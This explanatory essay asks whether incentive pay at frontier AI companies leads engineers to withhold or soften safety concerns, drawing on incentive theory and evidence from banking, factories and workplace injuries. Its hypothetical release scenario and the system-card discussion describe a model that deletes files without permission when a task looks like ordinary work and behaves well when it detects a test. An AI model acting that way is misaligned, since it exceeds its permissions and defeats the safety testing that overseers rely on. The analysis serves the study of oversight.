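# Engineer incentive pay and the suppression of safety concerns in AI development

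## What is incentive pay, and how could it silence a safety concern?

Incentive pay is pay that depends on results or on the company's value, such as bonuses, piece rates, sales commissions and shares. Employers use it to get more of what they want from staff without watching them all day. In jobs where the employer wants several things but can measure only some of them, incentive pay creates what economists call the multitask problem. Staff shift their effort toward the parts of the job that are measured and away from parts that are hard to measure, such as safety.

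Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general AI models. Part of their technical staff's pay is incentive pay, and some of these staff test the models for dangerous behaviour before release. A safety concern is a worry among staff that a model, test result, release or practice could cause serious harm. Many of these worries are about alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers and users intend. Suppression is any process that leads people not to look for a safety concern, or to keep it to themselves, soften it or ignore it, whether or not anyone intends that outcome.

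### The forms of pay

An engineer receives her salary whether or not the model ships on time, so it gives her no direct reason to prefer one test result to another, although she loses it if she loses the job. A bonus is a further payment, usually yearly, that depends on her own rating, her team's targets or the company's results. If the bonus is for shipping by a certain date, she loses money when the release is late, while a bonus based on her yearly rating gives whoever writes the rating power over her pay.

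Equity means shares, options or similar units whose value rises and falls with the company's. The company promises a block of units at the outset, and the employee gradually comes to own them, a process called vesting. Suppose a company grants an engineer 4,800 units that vest at 100 a month over four years. After eighteen months she owns 1,800. If she resigns or the company dismisses her, she normally loses the other 3,000. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, raised this problem about OpenAI, which can dismiss most of its staff at will. Dismissal could cost them large future payouts.

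Equity can therefore discourage her from asking for a delay in two ways: the delay could lower the value of her units, and she could be dismissed for asking. Suppose the delay would lower the company's value by 1 per cent. She would lose the equivalent of 48 units across her whole grant, and every other shareholder would lose in the same proportion. If she were dismissed, she alone would lose 3,000 units. If she simply weighs each loss by its likelihood, a 1.6 per cent chance of dismissal counts for as much as the certain fall in value. The figures are made up, but over a wide range of figures the risk of dismissal outweighs the effect of one delay on the share price. Equity also gives her some reason to want a safe product, since a scandal would lower the value of her units too, but only when the company itself ends up paying for the harm.

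Shares in a private company have no public market. Staff cash them in mainly through a tender offer, an organised sale in which they may sell some of their shares to investors. These sales are occasional, so bad news in the weeks before one could cost staff money.

Promotion works as delayed pay. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, gave the standard account. In its simplest version, two workers compete for the higher of two wages fixed in advance, and whoever produces more wins it. Each worker adds effort until the burden of a little more equals the expected gain, which is the gap between the wages multiplied by the rise in her chance of winning. Lazear and Rosen showed that when workers are indifferent to risk, pay by rank can produce the same efficient effort as pay by output. Gibbs (1995), in *Incentive compensation in a corporate hierarchy*,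 studied the personnel records of middle managers at one firm and found that promotions went with large increases in lifetime earnings, as long as performance held up afterwards. Ekinci, Kauhanen and Waldman argue that bonuses serve a separate purpose alongside promotion, and tested their model on one firm's records and on data covering much of the Finnish economy.

This evidence comes from ordinary firms, and AI companies may promote differently, but competition for promotion probably creates similar incentives there. An engineer competing for promotion stands to lose from anything that makes her look worse than her peers, even if no bonus formula penalises it.

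### Four days before a release

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at a frontier AI company gives a new model tasks that it could finish fastest by deleting files it has no permission to touch. The model asks before deleting anything when a task looks like a test, but it sometimes deletes the files when she rewrites the same task to resemble ordinary customer work. The good score in the draft safety report came from tasks that looked like tests. The release is four days away, and she must decide whether to ask for a delay.

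Researchers call what she has found evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses the term for models that adjust their reasoning or answers in response to cues that they are being evaluated. In all six models studied, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. This matters for safety testing because a test is of little use if behaviour during the test does not predict behaviour afterwards.

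OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied a model release in September, describes a real case much like this one. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test the model. It found that the model's written reasoning showed awareness of the evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model being aligned. OpenAI released the model anyway, but it published Apollo's conclusion, so this particular concern was not hidden.

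Our evaluator's result is open to honest doubt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises mixed findings on how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, but Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. A sceptical colleague could also ask whether the rewritten tasks differ from the originals in some other way, and four days may be too few to find out. Pay can then influence the outcome without anyone lying, because it only has to sway a judgement that could reasonably go either way.

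Incentive pay could silence a safety concern by influencing whether an engineer looks for the problem, whether she reports it, how strongly she puts it, and whether her manager acts.

Nobody had asked her to spend time rewriting the tasks. If her rating had depended on how many standard tests she finished before launch, she would have had good reason to run only those. This kind of suppression is the hardest to detect. *Reading the Wind*, a study of how leaders' negative emotions affect employee silence, distinguishes silence, which means knowingly withholding a concern, from having nothing to say. An evaluator who never ran the extra tests has nothing to say, so a survey about speaking up would miss her.

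She now has to decide whether to report the result. Studies of hospitals distinguish two motives for keeping quiet. *I feel I have no voice*, on hospital doctors in Ireland, describes them as fear of the consequences and the expectation that nothing will change. Her pay mainly affects the fear, because unvested equity gives her more to lose by quarrelling with the people who decide her future. It does not make a report seem pointless. Still, one experience can produce both motives. *Patterns and Potential Relationships of Organizational Silence Types Among Clinical Nurses*, a review of earlier studies, describes nurses whose concerns went unaddressed while others came to regard them as troublemakers. Colleagues who watch this learn that speaking up is both risky and useless. If AI companies are similar, the treatment of the last person who asked for a delay may matter to our evaluator as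 much as anything in her contract.

If she does report, "The model shows some sensitivity to context" and "our main safety result cannot support this release" might both describe her data. The milder sentence carries less risk for her, and she can defend it as scientific caution. This softening is hard to study because a softened report still counts as a report. The Astra release shows how much summaries of the same evidence can differ. OpenAI described the model as better aligned than its predecessor, while acknowledging that evaluation awareness limited its tests. Transformer called the most consequential evidence for the model's alignment "questionable at best". Neither account shows that pay contributed to the difference.

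Her manager also holds equity, and may have promised the release date to other people. Researchers who study hospitals use the term "deaf effect" for organisations in which staff voice warnings and nobody acts on them. Written rules are meant to prevent this. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), for example, OpenAI says it expects managers to take concerns seriously and escalate them promptly. How managers respond affects what staff tell them next time. In three studies summarised by NYU Stern, a laboratory experiment and two surveys of employees, people who felt they had little power tended to withhold concerns, but this effect was much weaker when they saw their supervisor as open to input. These findings suggest, though the studies did not test it, that a manager's launch bonus could lead a team to withhold concerns even if its members have no bonus.

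### Silence that nobody orders

Some silencing is deliberate. OpenAI once required departing employees to sign a promise not to disparage the company in order to keep their vested equity. It has since removed that policy, The Information reported. Retaliation, or punishing someone for raising a concern, is also deliberate. OpenAI's current policy prohibits it and defines it broadly to include dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities and subtler treatment, such as a pattern of isolating the person.

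The same policy excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from the definition. Any employer would need an exception like this, since people who raise concerns must still be open to criticism. But the exception also covers the cases where outsiders will find it hardest to tell punishment from ordinary management. A middling rating, a smaller equity grant next year or a promotion that goes to someone else could be either. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes an unnamed insider who expected official reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". One person's expectation doesn't prove that such consequences occur, but expecting them may be enough to keep someone quiet.

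Silence can also arise without any threat, real or imagined. Our evaluator might say nothing because a delay would postpone a tender offer that her colleagues are relying on to buy homes. Researchers call withholding information for the sake of others "prosocial silence". Equity makes it more likely because everyone she works with shares the financial cost of bad news. The designers of equity plans probably never intended this effect. A ban on retaliation doesn't prevent this kind of silence, because there is no retaliator to punish.

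### Inside the company and outside it

Most of the evaluator's options are internal, such as raising the result in a launch meeting, writing to her manager or using an anonymous line. Whistleblowing, in the narrower sense, means going further and taking the matter to outsiders such as a regulator, a legislator or the press. But *Promoting internal whistleblowing in organizations*, a review from the University of Lorraine, also applies the word to reports through a company's own hotline or ombudsman.

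OpenAI's policy, for example, recommends that employees raise AI safety concerns internally through normal business discussion. If that fails, they can go to the Compliance team or use an anonymous line that Compliance runs. Compliance consults experts and may take the matter to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or a committee of the board. The company investigates suspected misconduct, but for a safety concern it checks only whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It also warns that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction. This approach is reasonable insofar as our evaluator accuses nobody of wrongdoing, but her concern could go through every step without changing the release date, and the people deciding would have a financial interest in the launch.

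The route outside the company is narrower. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the state's law on frontier AI, which protects employees responsible for managing the gravest risks when they go to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company, but not when they go to the press. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. Evidence that a safety test is unreliable might not show a danger on that scale. An employee who reported it could still be protected if the company went on to make a materially misleading statement about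 catastrophic risk, which the transparency rules forbid.

People generally report concerns internally first. *Call on AI Companies* says that three-quarters of those who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays for tips about financial wrongdoing, had initially raised the matter within their organisations. But reporting internally does not guarantee protection from retaliation. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, notes that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases the Commission documented involved people who had first reported internally. Since most people start by reporting internally, this figure does not establish that internal reports are more dangerous than external ones.

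### Why the evidence comes from other industries

No public dataset links the pay of AI engineers to the concerns they raise or withhold. AIWI has designed a survey that asks AI company insiders about barriers to speaking up, and has explained how it will screen the answers it collects. Research on whistleblowing outside AI is also limited, because much of it is hypothetical. The Lorraine review estimates that about 60 per cent of empirical studies of internal reporting ask people what they would do in an imagined situation. Case studies describe real whistleblowers, but these people are hardly typical of employees who raise a concern. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that between 57 and 67 per cent of its whistleblowers, drawn from many industries, suffered retaliation.

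Mining, oil, trucking, aviation and banking offer better evidence because they have records of what employers paid for and what went wrong afterwards. Mines and trucking firms have enough accidents for researchers to compare accident rates under different pay plans. AI companies have no agreed count of harms that would allow the same comparison.

The harms also differ. A rockfall injures someone during the shift in which the crew cut a corner, but a flaw in a model may do its damage months after release, when the bonus has been paid and the engineer has moved to another team. That damage is also hard to trace to one decision, because the training, the tests, the release and the user's own conduct all contribute. The same difficulty arises under California's law, which excludes harm from a model in combination with other software unless someone can establish that the model "materially" contributed.

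The most important difference between miners and AI engineers is who gets hurt. A miner who skips a safety check to earn a production bonus risks being injured himself, and that fear counteracts the bonus. An AI engineer has no comparable deterrent, since most of the people a faulty model could harm are strangers, so the mining evidence may understate the danger at AI companies. Other differences suggest that it may overstate the danger. Engineers with scarce skills can find new jobs more easily than most miners, and some do speak up. Transformer quoted two OpenAI researchers who said publicly, around the time of the Astra launch, that they were "deeply" and "very" worried about developments with the model. Aviation certification and banking are closer comparisons than mining, because there too the people who approve a risk are rarely the ones who suffer if they are wrong.

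## Why does economic theory predict that paying for output reduces safety work?

Early economic models of incentive pay usually gave the worker a single task, so a bigger bonus led to more work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave the worker several tasks and showed that a bonus also affects how she divides her attention among them.

Holmstrom and Milgrom were trying to explain why so many employers pay a flat wage even when they have good measures of output and staff who would respond to a bonus. One of their examples was a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the test covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom found an answer in the critics' argument, which implies that a bonus for measured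 work can draw effort away from work that isn't measured.

### A model with two kinds of work

Suppose an engineer divides her effort between output, t1, and safety, t2. An additional unit of output effort is worth B1 to the firm, and an additional unit of safety effort is worth B2. The firm's measure of output equals t1 plus a random error with variance s1², and it has no measure of safety effort. It pays her a fixed salary plus a bonus of b1 for each unit of measured output.

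The noise makes her pay uncertain, and r measures how much she dislikes that uncertainty. To keep her, the firm has to compensate her for the risk, which costs it ½·r·s1²·b1². This is why the firm doesn't pay her the full value of her output.

Her effort has a personal cost, C, that depends on both t1 and t2. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that people enjoy work up to a point, so the cost is lowest at some positive amount of effort. An engineer on a flat salary will therefore supply that amount out of interest, pride or concern for the result. The assumption matters because if she did no safety work without a bonus for it, an output bonus would have none to displace.

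The last part of the model is competition between output and safety work for her attention. C12 is how much harder one more unit of output effort makes the next unit of safety effort, and it is positive when the two compete. C11 and C22 are the rates at which each kind of effort becomes more burdensome as she does more of it.

The engineer increases her output effort until a little more would cost her as much as the bonus pays. She increases her safety effort only until a little more would cost her anything at all, since nobody pays her for it. When the bonus goes up she does more output work, which makes safety work more burdensome, so she cuts back on safety by C12/C22 for each extra unit of output effort. The firm anticipates this and chooses the bonus that makes the total gain to both sides as large as possible. (The fixed salary only divides that gain between them.) The best rate is

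b1 = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·s1²·(C11 − C12²/C22))

The numerator is the value of a unit of output effort minus the value of the safety effort it displaces. The denominator grows with the engineer's risk aversion, the noise in the measure, and C11 − C12²/C22, which is large when her output effort responds only weakly to pay.

As an example, suppose the cost of effort is ½(t1−1)² + ½(t2−1)² + ½(t1−1)(t2−1). This cost is lowest when both efforts equal 1, so she chooses that level from her own motivation, without any bonus. Here C11 = C22 = 1 and C12 = ½. If B1 = 1 and r·s1² = 1, the formula becomes (1 − ½·B2)/1.75. Each unit of bonus raises output effort by 4/3 and lowers safety effort by 2/3.

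| Value of safety effort to the firm (B2) | Best bonus rate (b1) | Output effort (t1) | Safety effort (t2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A firm that places no value on safety effort sets a bonus rate of 0.57, and the engineer's safety effort falls by 38 per cent. A firm that values safety effort and output equally halves the rate but still accepts a 19 per cent fall in safety effort, because the extra output is worth more to it. Even a firm that cares about safety and has designed its pay well can therefore lose some safety work. If the firm that values both equally set the rate at 0.57 by mistake, the lost safety and the added burden and risk to the engineer would exactly offset the value of the extra output, and the firm would be no better off than if it paid no bonus.

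When B2 is above 2, the best rate is negative, so the firm would charge the engineer for producing more. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a worker who can freely lower her measured output would defeat such a scheme. In that case, a flat salary is the best the firm can do, even if it measures output perfectly.

The problem comes entirely from the difficulty of measuring safety effort. If the firm with B2 = 1 could measure it perfectly, the general version of the formula would set pay at 0.50 for output and 0.75 for safety, and safety effort would rise to 1.67. The firm could pay a larger output bonus because the safety bonus would offset its effect on safety effort.

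Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered a case in which an hour of work is equally tiring whatever task a worker spends it on. Any output bonus would then lead an engineer to put all her effort into output, because time spent on safety earns her nothing extra. If the product is worthless without the neglected work, the firm should pay a flat wage, even to workers who don't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the example of construction deadlines. Contracts for commercial buildings often reward the builder for finishing on time, but contracts for remodelling a house seldom do, although delays are common and can badly disrupt the household. They argue that commercial work is more standardised, so buyers can specify and check its quality, while a homeowner can't easily measure a builder's attention to detail. A launch bonus at an AI company resembles a bonus for remodelling a house on time insofar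 as nobody can yet check the quality of a safety evaluation very well.

Holmstrom and Milgrom thought their model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, so it fits an annual bonus better than equity that vests over four years. It also deals only with how the engineer spends her time. In the model, she never learns anything that her employer doesn't know, so she never has to decide whether to report it.

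### Paying for bad news

In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) model that decision. A worker chooses high or low effort, which her employer can't observe. She then learns privately how likely the project is to succeed and tells the employer, truthfully or not. The employer cancels the project or lets it run, and pays her according to what happens, but never less than some minimum.

Suppose an engineer earns a bonus only if her project succeeds. If she believes it has a 20 per cent chance of success and that a warning would lead to cancellation, she keeps quiet, because a 20 per cent chance of the bonus is better than none. To get the warning, the employer therefore has to pay her something extra when it cancels the project because of what she reports. Levitt and Snyder showed that the best contract pays most when a project goes ahead and succeeds, least when it goes ahead and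 fails, and an amount in between when her warning stops it.

Paying an engineer for warnings weakens her reason to work hard at the start, because she loses less if the project fails. If a warning leads the employer to cancel the project, nobody finds out how it would have turned out, so the employer can't tell a hard worker with bad luck from an idle one. To restore her effort, the employer has to raise the bonus for success.

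A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the firm gains 60 from a success and loses 60 from a failure, so it loses money on average on any project with less than a 50 per cent chance of success. With low effort, every chance of success is equally likely. High effort costs the engineer 1 and makes good prospects more common, so that an 80 per cent chance turns up twice as often as a 40 per cent one. If the firm never cancels a project, a success bonus of 6 is enough to secure high effort. If it cancels every project below 50 per cent, it has to pay 12 for a success and 6 for a warning. Her average bonus then rises from 4 to 8.5, and this increase uses up nearly all of the 5 that the firm saves by avoiding failures. Under Levitt and Snyder's formula, the firm does best to cancel only projects below about 36 per cent, and to pay about 8.5 for a success and 3 for a warning.

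When the chance of success is between 36 and 50 per cent, the firm receives an honest warning and believes it, but carries on because its staff would work less hard if it always stopped. This is a problem for safety because it gives a firm a sound business reason to ignore some warnings it knows to be true. In the model, the firm bears the resulting losses, and it would have even less reason to stop if the public bore them.

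Such a policy is also hard to follow, because once the firm hears that a project will probably lose money, it will want to cancel, whatever it promised. Levitt and Snyder found that if the firm can't commit to the policy, warnings may become so expensive that it prefers not to ask for them. The firm can avoid this problem by letting the worker decide whether to cancel, with the same three levels of pay. She then cancels exactly those projects that the firm would cancel under its best policy.

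An employer doesn't have to pay extra for warnings when it can use them without changing the project's result. For example, it might license a rival technology as a backup and still learn whether its own project worked. But delaying the launch or assigning more engineers to the project changes the result.

An employer can also pay less for bad news when it comes from someone who had no hand in the work. Levitt and Snyder give the example of independent auditors, and an evaluator testing a model that other people built is in a similar position. They add that an auditor who later discovers her own mistake has the same reason to hide it as anyone else. The evaluator four days before release could have that reason too, if the good score in the draft report was hers. Levitt and Snyder had no systematic data to test any of this directly, and they supported it with anecdotes from business, policing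 and the law.

### Competition for talent

A firm that understood the multitask problem would keep its output bonuses modest, but *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) explains why competing firms may be unable to. In its model, each worker does one task that the firm can measure and another that it can't, such as managing risk or cooperating with colleagues. Workers do the unmeasured task only because they think it is right. Some are more talented than others at the measured task, but employers can't tell in advance which ones.

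A firm can attract talented workers by offering a lower salary and a larger bonus. Talented workers gain because they will earn large bonuses, while less talented workers would earn less and stay away. Rival firms have to do the same or lose their best staff, so bonuses rise above the level that balances measured and unmeasured work. Workers then put less effort into unmeasured work, although every firm would have preferred to protect it.

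Extending the earlier example shows the size of the effect. With B2 = 1 and no noise in the measure, the best bonus rate is 0.50 and safety effort is 0.67. Suppose talented engineers produce 0.3 units more than others for the same effort. Under perfect competition, Bénabou and Tirole's condition sets the talented engineers' bonus rate at 0.80, the lowest rate at which less talented engineers gain nothing by taking the same contract. The talented engineers' safety effort then falls to 0.47. Less talented engineers keep the balanced contract, so the engineers every firm wants neglect safety the most.

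Bénabou and Tirole use the same reasoning to explain why firms make little use of deferral (paying part of a bonus years later) and clawback (taking pay back if harm comes to light). Each firm would like to use them more, but can't do so unless its competitors do too. They quote Sandy Weill, the former head of Citigroup, who described banks' reasoning about pay to the US inquiry into the financial crisis: "this one's doing it, so how can I not do it".

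The cited evidence supports parts of this account. When an American windscreen company replaced hourly wages with piece rates, productivity rose by 44 per cent. Lazear found that about half of the gain came from changes in who joined and who left, so incentive pay does attract a different workforce. Cuñat and Guadalupe found that when deregulation increased competition among US banks, the variable part of executives' pay rose and the fixed part fell. Neither study measured whether unrewarded work suffered.

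Some competition improves welfare in the model. A single dominant employer sets bonuses too low to avoid paying talented staff more than it has to, so welfare is highest at an intermediate level of competition. The result also depends on what firms compete for. Bénabou and Tirole found that competition is harmless or beneficial if workers are equally skilled and differ only in how much they care about the unmeasured task. AI companies would therefore have the problem if they competed for the most productive engineers rather than the most conscientious ones.

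### Loan officers on commission

*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) provides a close test of the multitask model. It studies a pilot at one of the largest US commercial banks. In 2005 the bank changed the pay of about half the officers who handled small business loans in its New England division. It cut their salaries by 20 per cent and added a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the dollar value of the loans they made, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly they made decisions. The other officers stayed on a fixed salary.

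The data covered more than 130 officers and 30,000 applications over two years. The bank had assigned officers to the commission group based on which of two old personnel computer systems they belonged to. The assignment wasn't random, but Agarwal and Ben-David found no significant differences between the groups in the year before the change. They then compared how each group's lending changed.

The bank had hoped that commission would bring in new customers, but the number and quality of applications hardly changed. Officers on commission instead approved more of them, making about 31 per cent more loans, and their average loan was 15 per cent larger. In 17 per cent of their approvals they offered more than the customer had requested, compared with 3.5 per cent among officers on salary. They also decided about three days faster, when a decision normally took around 40 days.

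The new loans looked as good as the old ones on paper, but the default rate rose by 24 per cent. Agarwal and Ben-David concluded that officers had begun to ignore what they call soft information, such as an unfavourable impression from an interview. In approval decisions, officers gave outside credit scores nearly twice as much weight as before, while the weight on their own risk ratings fell by two-thirds and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. If evaluators responded similarly, they would still report every standard test score but would give less weight to their own doubts about what the scores meant.

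The bank had tried to prevent this by making officers ineligible for the bonus if reviewers judged more than 5 per cent of their approvals unsatisfactory. But reviewers saw mostly the hard information in a file, which had not got worse. The bank's risk managers discovered the problem only when loans began to default, and the bank abandoned the scheme early in 2006. It learned from its mistake within about a year because it kept the loans on its own books and could count the defaults.

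The study has two weaknesses. When the bank changed the officers' pay, it also asked them to find new business, which could explain some of the effect. And nobody recorded the soft information directly, so Agarwal and Ben-David had to infer from the defaults and ratings that the officers neglected it. In an earlier paper on small business loan officers at a major bank, Agarwal and Wang reported the same 24 per cent rise in defaults and found that the bank lost money by switching to incentive pay. The matching figure suggests that the two papers may describe the same pilot, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

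*Incentivizing Calculated Risktaking*, by Cole, Kanz and Klapper, found that pay can affect judgement as well as effort. The paper reports an experiment with professional loan officers at a bank in India, many with long experience. Officers whose pay made approval attractive rated the same loans as significantly less risky than officers whose pay depended on how the loans performed. This goes beyond Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which a worker neglects a task but still judges it accurately. It also suggests that the evaluator who chooses the milder of two descriptions of her result may sincerely believe it.

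### Secret inspectors in Chinese factories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment that came closer to the conditions of the model. The 126 workers, at five firms in Fujian province, packed or assembled clocks, alarms and navigation devices. Managers counted each worker's output but checked at most 5 per cent of items for defects, without recording who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors to check every item in secret, so they could measure quality while the workers believed, correctly, that their managers could not.

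Each worker went through an ordinary period, then a period with a bonus and one without, in random order. Workers earned the bonus for each item above an hourly target, which averaged 24 per cent above normal output. The bonus came to about 40 per cent of base pay. In the period without a bonus, workers received only a letter of encouragement, to separate the effect of the money from the effect of attention.

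Output was 25.6 per cent higher with the bonus than in the ordinary period, and 9.4 per cent higher with the letter. The defect rate rose from 0.9 per cent in the ordinary period to 1.2 per cent with the letter and 1.6 per cent with the bonus. The simple difference in defects between the bonus and the letter fell just short of statistical significance, but the difference was clear when the researchers compared each worker with herself. The number of good items still rose, so on these figures the bonus may well have been worth paying. That judgment would be very different if one of the additional defects could cause a disaster.

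The effect came almost entirely from workers on flat hourly wages. The bonus raised their output by 29 per cent more than the letter did, and their defect rate nearly doubled. Workers who were already on piece rates produced only 3.7 per cent more, with no significant change in defects. The published version of *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) also reports a statistically significant trade-off only for workers on flat pay. The researchers suggest that piece-rate workers were already close to their limit. If so, quality might have fallen earlier, when the firm introduced piece rates, and an experiment that adds a bonus on top would miss that loss.

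Other experiments have often found no such trade-off. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as mixed, with small effects. Teachers in Kenya and India whose pay depended on some test results improved those results without harming unrewarded outcomes, though Holmstrom and Milgrom had used teacher pay as their example of where such harm might occur. In another study, workers on piece rates did better work than workers on flat wages.

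Whether anyone can see the neglected work may explain much of the difference. The windscreen fitters on piece rates had to replace faulty installations at their own expense. When two of the same researchers tested bonuses at one of the Fujian factories, on a task where managers could observe quality, quality didn't fall. A journal that paid its referees to report on time got faster reports. The editor knew who the referees were, and the quality of their recommendations to him or her held up, but their anonymous comments to authors became slightly shorter. An evaluator's colleagues can notice a missing standard test more easily than an extra test that she never thought of or decided not to run.

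### When the argument fails

The prediction reverses if safety work and output help each other. With C12 at −½ instead of ½, and B2 still 1, the best bonus rate in the worked example rises to 0.86, and safety effort rises with it, from 1 to 1.57. Safety work and output do help each other in much of engineering. An engineer who finds out why a model deletes files without permission may also be fixing something that customers would complain about, and a well-understood system is easier to improve. They help each other much less in the last days before a launch, when another test can only delay the launch or leave the schedule unchanged. Incentive pay may therefore do little harm to safety during development and considerably more just before a release.

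Staff who care strongly about safety offer some protection, mainly when they are unwilling to depart from their own standards. If the engineer's own motivation supplied a safety effort of 3 instead of 1, a bonus rate of 0.57 would still reduce it by 0.38, though she would remain far more careful than her colleague. If she instead started at 1 but minded departures from her standard four times as much (C22 = 4), the best bonus rate with B2 = 1 would be 0.45, and her safety effort would fall only to 0.94. A firm could reasonably pay such people large bonuses, but it would have trouble identifying them in advance. Cole, Kanz and Klapper's study of loan officers also suggests that pay can change what a person thinks her standard requires, even if she holds to it.

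Reputation can encourage safety work in two ways. An engineer who expects colleagues or future employers to find out about careless work has a reason to avoid it even if no bonus depends on it, which is probably why the trade-off so often disappears when quality is visible. A company that expects failures to damage its reputation has a higher B2 and should choose smaller output bonuses. Both effects depend on someone tracing the harm to its source, which is often hard with AI models.

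The models also treat the firm's valuation of safety as the right one. Holmstrom and Milgrom's best bonus is the one that is best for the firm and the worker together. In the worked example, suppose safety effort is worth 1 to the firm but 2 to society, because half of its benefit goes to people outside the firm. The firm pays a bonus of 0.29, which results in safety effort of 0.81, but the best bonus for society is zero. Better pay design inside the firm would not close this gap, because the firm is already paying the bonus that is best for it. Bénabou and Tirole (2015), in their slides for *Bonus Culture*, add a similar term for benefits to outsiders such as consumers and taxpayers, and note that it only strengthens their results.

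There is reason to think that AI companies undervalue safety in this way. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. The supplier may invest less in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of what it spends. The firms that build the products generally invest more than would maximise that profit, because they compete with each other. The result is theoretical, but the model suppliers that may underinvest are also the companies that employ the evaluators. A company in that position would choose a larger output bonus than the public would want, even if it fully understood the multitask problem.

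## Do production bonuses raise the number of accidents?

The experiments with loan officers and factory workers measured bad debts and faulty goods. Other researchers have looked for the same effect in work where a shortcut can injure or kill someone. Most have studied piece rates, which pay workers a set amount for each unit they produce.

Comparing injuries in jobs with and without production bonuses can mislead. People who don't mind risk may choose jobs that pay for output, and employers may use this kind of pay mostly in work that is already dangerous. Either would make incentive pay look more harmful than it is. Workers on a bonus may also hide their injuries to keep earning, which would make it look less harmful than it is. Assigning pay schemes at random would remove the first two problems, but researchers can't ethically do that where people could get hurt.

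### A safety rule in a simulated plant

In *Incentive Schemes Increase Risky Behavior in a Safety-Critical Working Task*, Brandhorst and Kluge (2022) avoided the ethical problem by simulating the danger. They trained 59 engineering students in Germany to run a simulated wastewater treatment plant on a computer. Over about five hours, each student started up the plant 48 times, once per simulated week. After week 12, the students read a newspaper article about an explosion at another plant owned by the same fictional company. The company then added three steps to the ten-step start-up procedure and made the longer version compulsory. The longer version was safer but slower, so the plant could produce less. Over the remaining 36 weeks, the software counted how often each student went back to the old procedure.

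Every student could earn up to a euro a week, half for output and half for following the safe procedure. The first group kept whatever it earned each week. Students in the second group were also promised a bonus that would raise their earnings to €50 if they reached 90 per cent of both the output and safety targets. Students in the third group received €50 at the start and had to pay back any shortfall in their earnings if they missed the same targets. The software also ran nine audits, announced in advance, and any student it caught breaking the rule lost that week's pay.

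Students on weekly pay broke the rule 0.67 times on average, or in about 2 per cent of the weeks when it applied. The average was 3.33 times (9 per cent) for students who had the money up front and 4.50 times (12.5 per cent) for those working towards a bonus. Both groups differed significantly from the students on weekly pay, but not from each other.

The size of these differences is very uncertain. Brandhorst and Kluge calculated that they needed 251 participants, and small experiments that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. The number of violations also varied widely within the bonus group, with an average of 4.50 and a standard deviation of 6.81. Because the number can't fall below zero, a few students who broke the rule often probably account for much of the average.

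It is also unclear why the bonus had this effect. The bonus depended on safety as much as on output, so a student couldn't earn it by ignoring safety. Brandhorst and Kluge suggest that merely having an incentive made students feel a conflict between the two goals and try to maximise their earnings. The 90 per cent threshold may be a simpler explanation. Under weekly pay every lapse cost a little money, whereas a student who stayed above the threshold would end up with €50 despite a few lapses. If so, the experiment shows the danger of a safety target that allows some lapses. The experiment had no group with a bonus for output alone, the case most relevant to Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory.

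### Injuries among workers on piece rates

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to compare workers whose pay the researchers did not set. The broadest such comparison is *Piece Rates and Workplace Injury* (Bender, Green and Heywood, 2012), which tests Adam Smith's remark that workmen on generous piece rates tend to overwork and ruin their health. It uses surveys from 2000 and 2005 covering 34,044 private-sector employees across Europe. About 13 per cent were on piece rates or similar productivity payments. Of these, 14.4 per cent said their work had injured them, compared with 7.5 per cent of the others.

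Part of this gap exists because piece rates are more common in manual work. After allowing for age, sex, country and other forms of incentive pay, Bender and colleagues found a gap of just over 5 percentage points overall, nearly 7 points among manual workers and 1.4 points among non-manual workers. Profit sharing was associated with fewer injuries, so the problem doesn't seem to extend to every kind of incentive pay.

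Bender and colleagues then tested whether dangerous jobs could explain the result. Among manual workers, the injury gap hardly changed when they controlled for industry, occupation, repetitive tasks and nine hazards, including heavy loads, smoke and extreme cold. It also remained when they controlled for long hours and fast work, which is surprising if piece rates cause injuries only by making people hurry. They suggest that the survey may have measured effort poorly, or that workers neglect things piece rates don't reward, such as maintaining machines and taking breaks. The second explanation is an example of the multitask problem.

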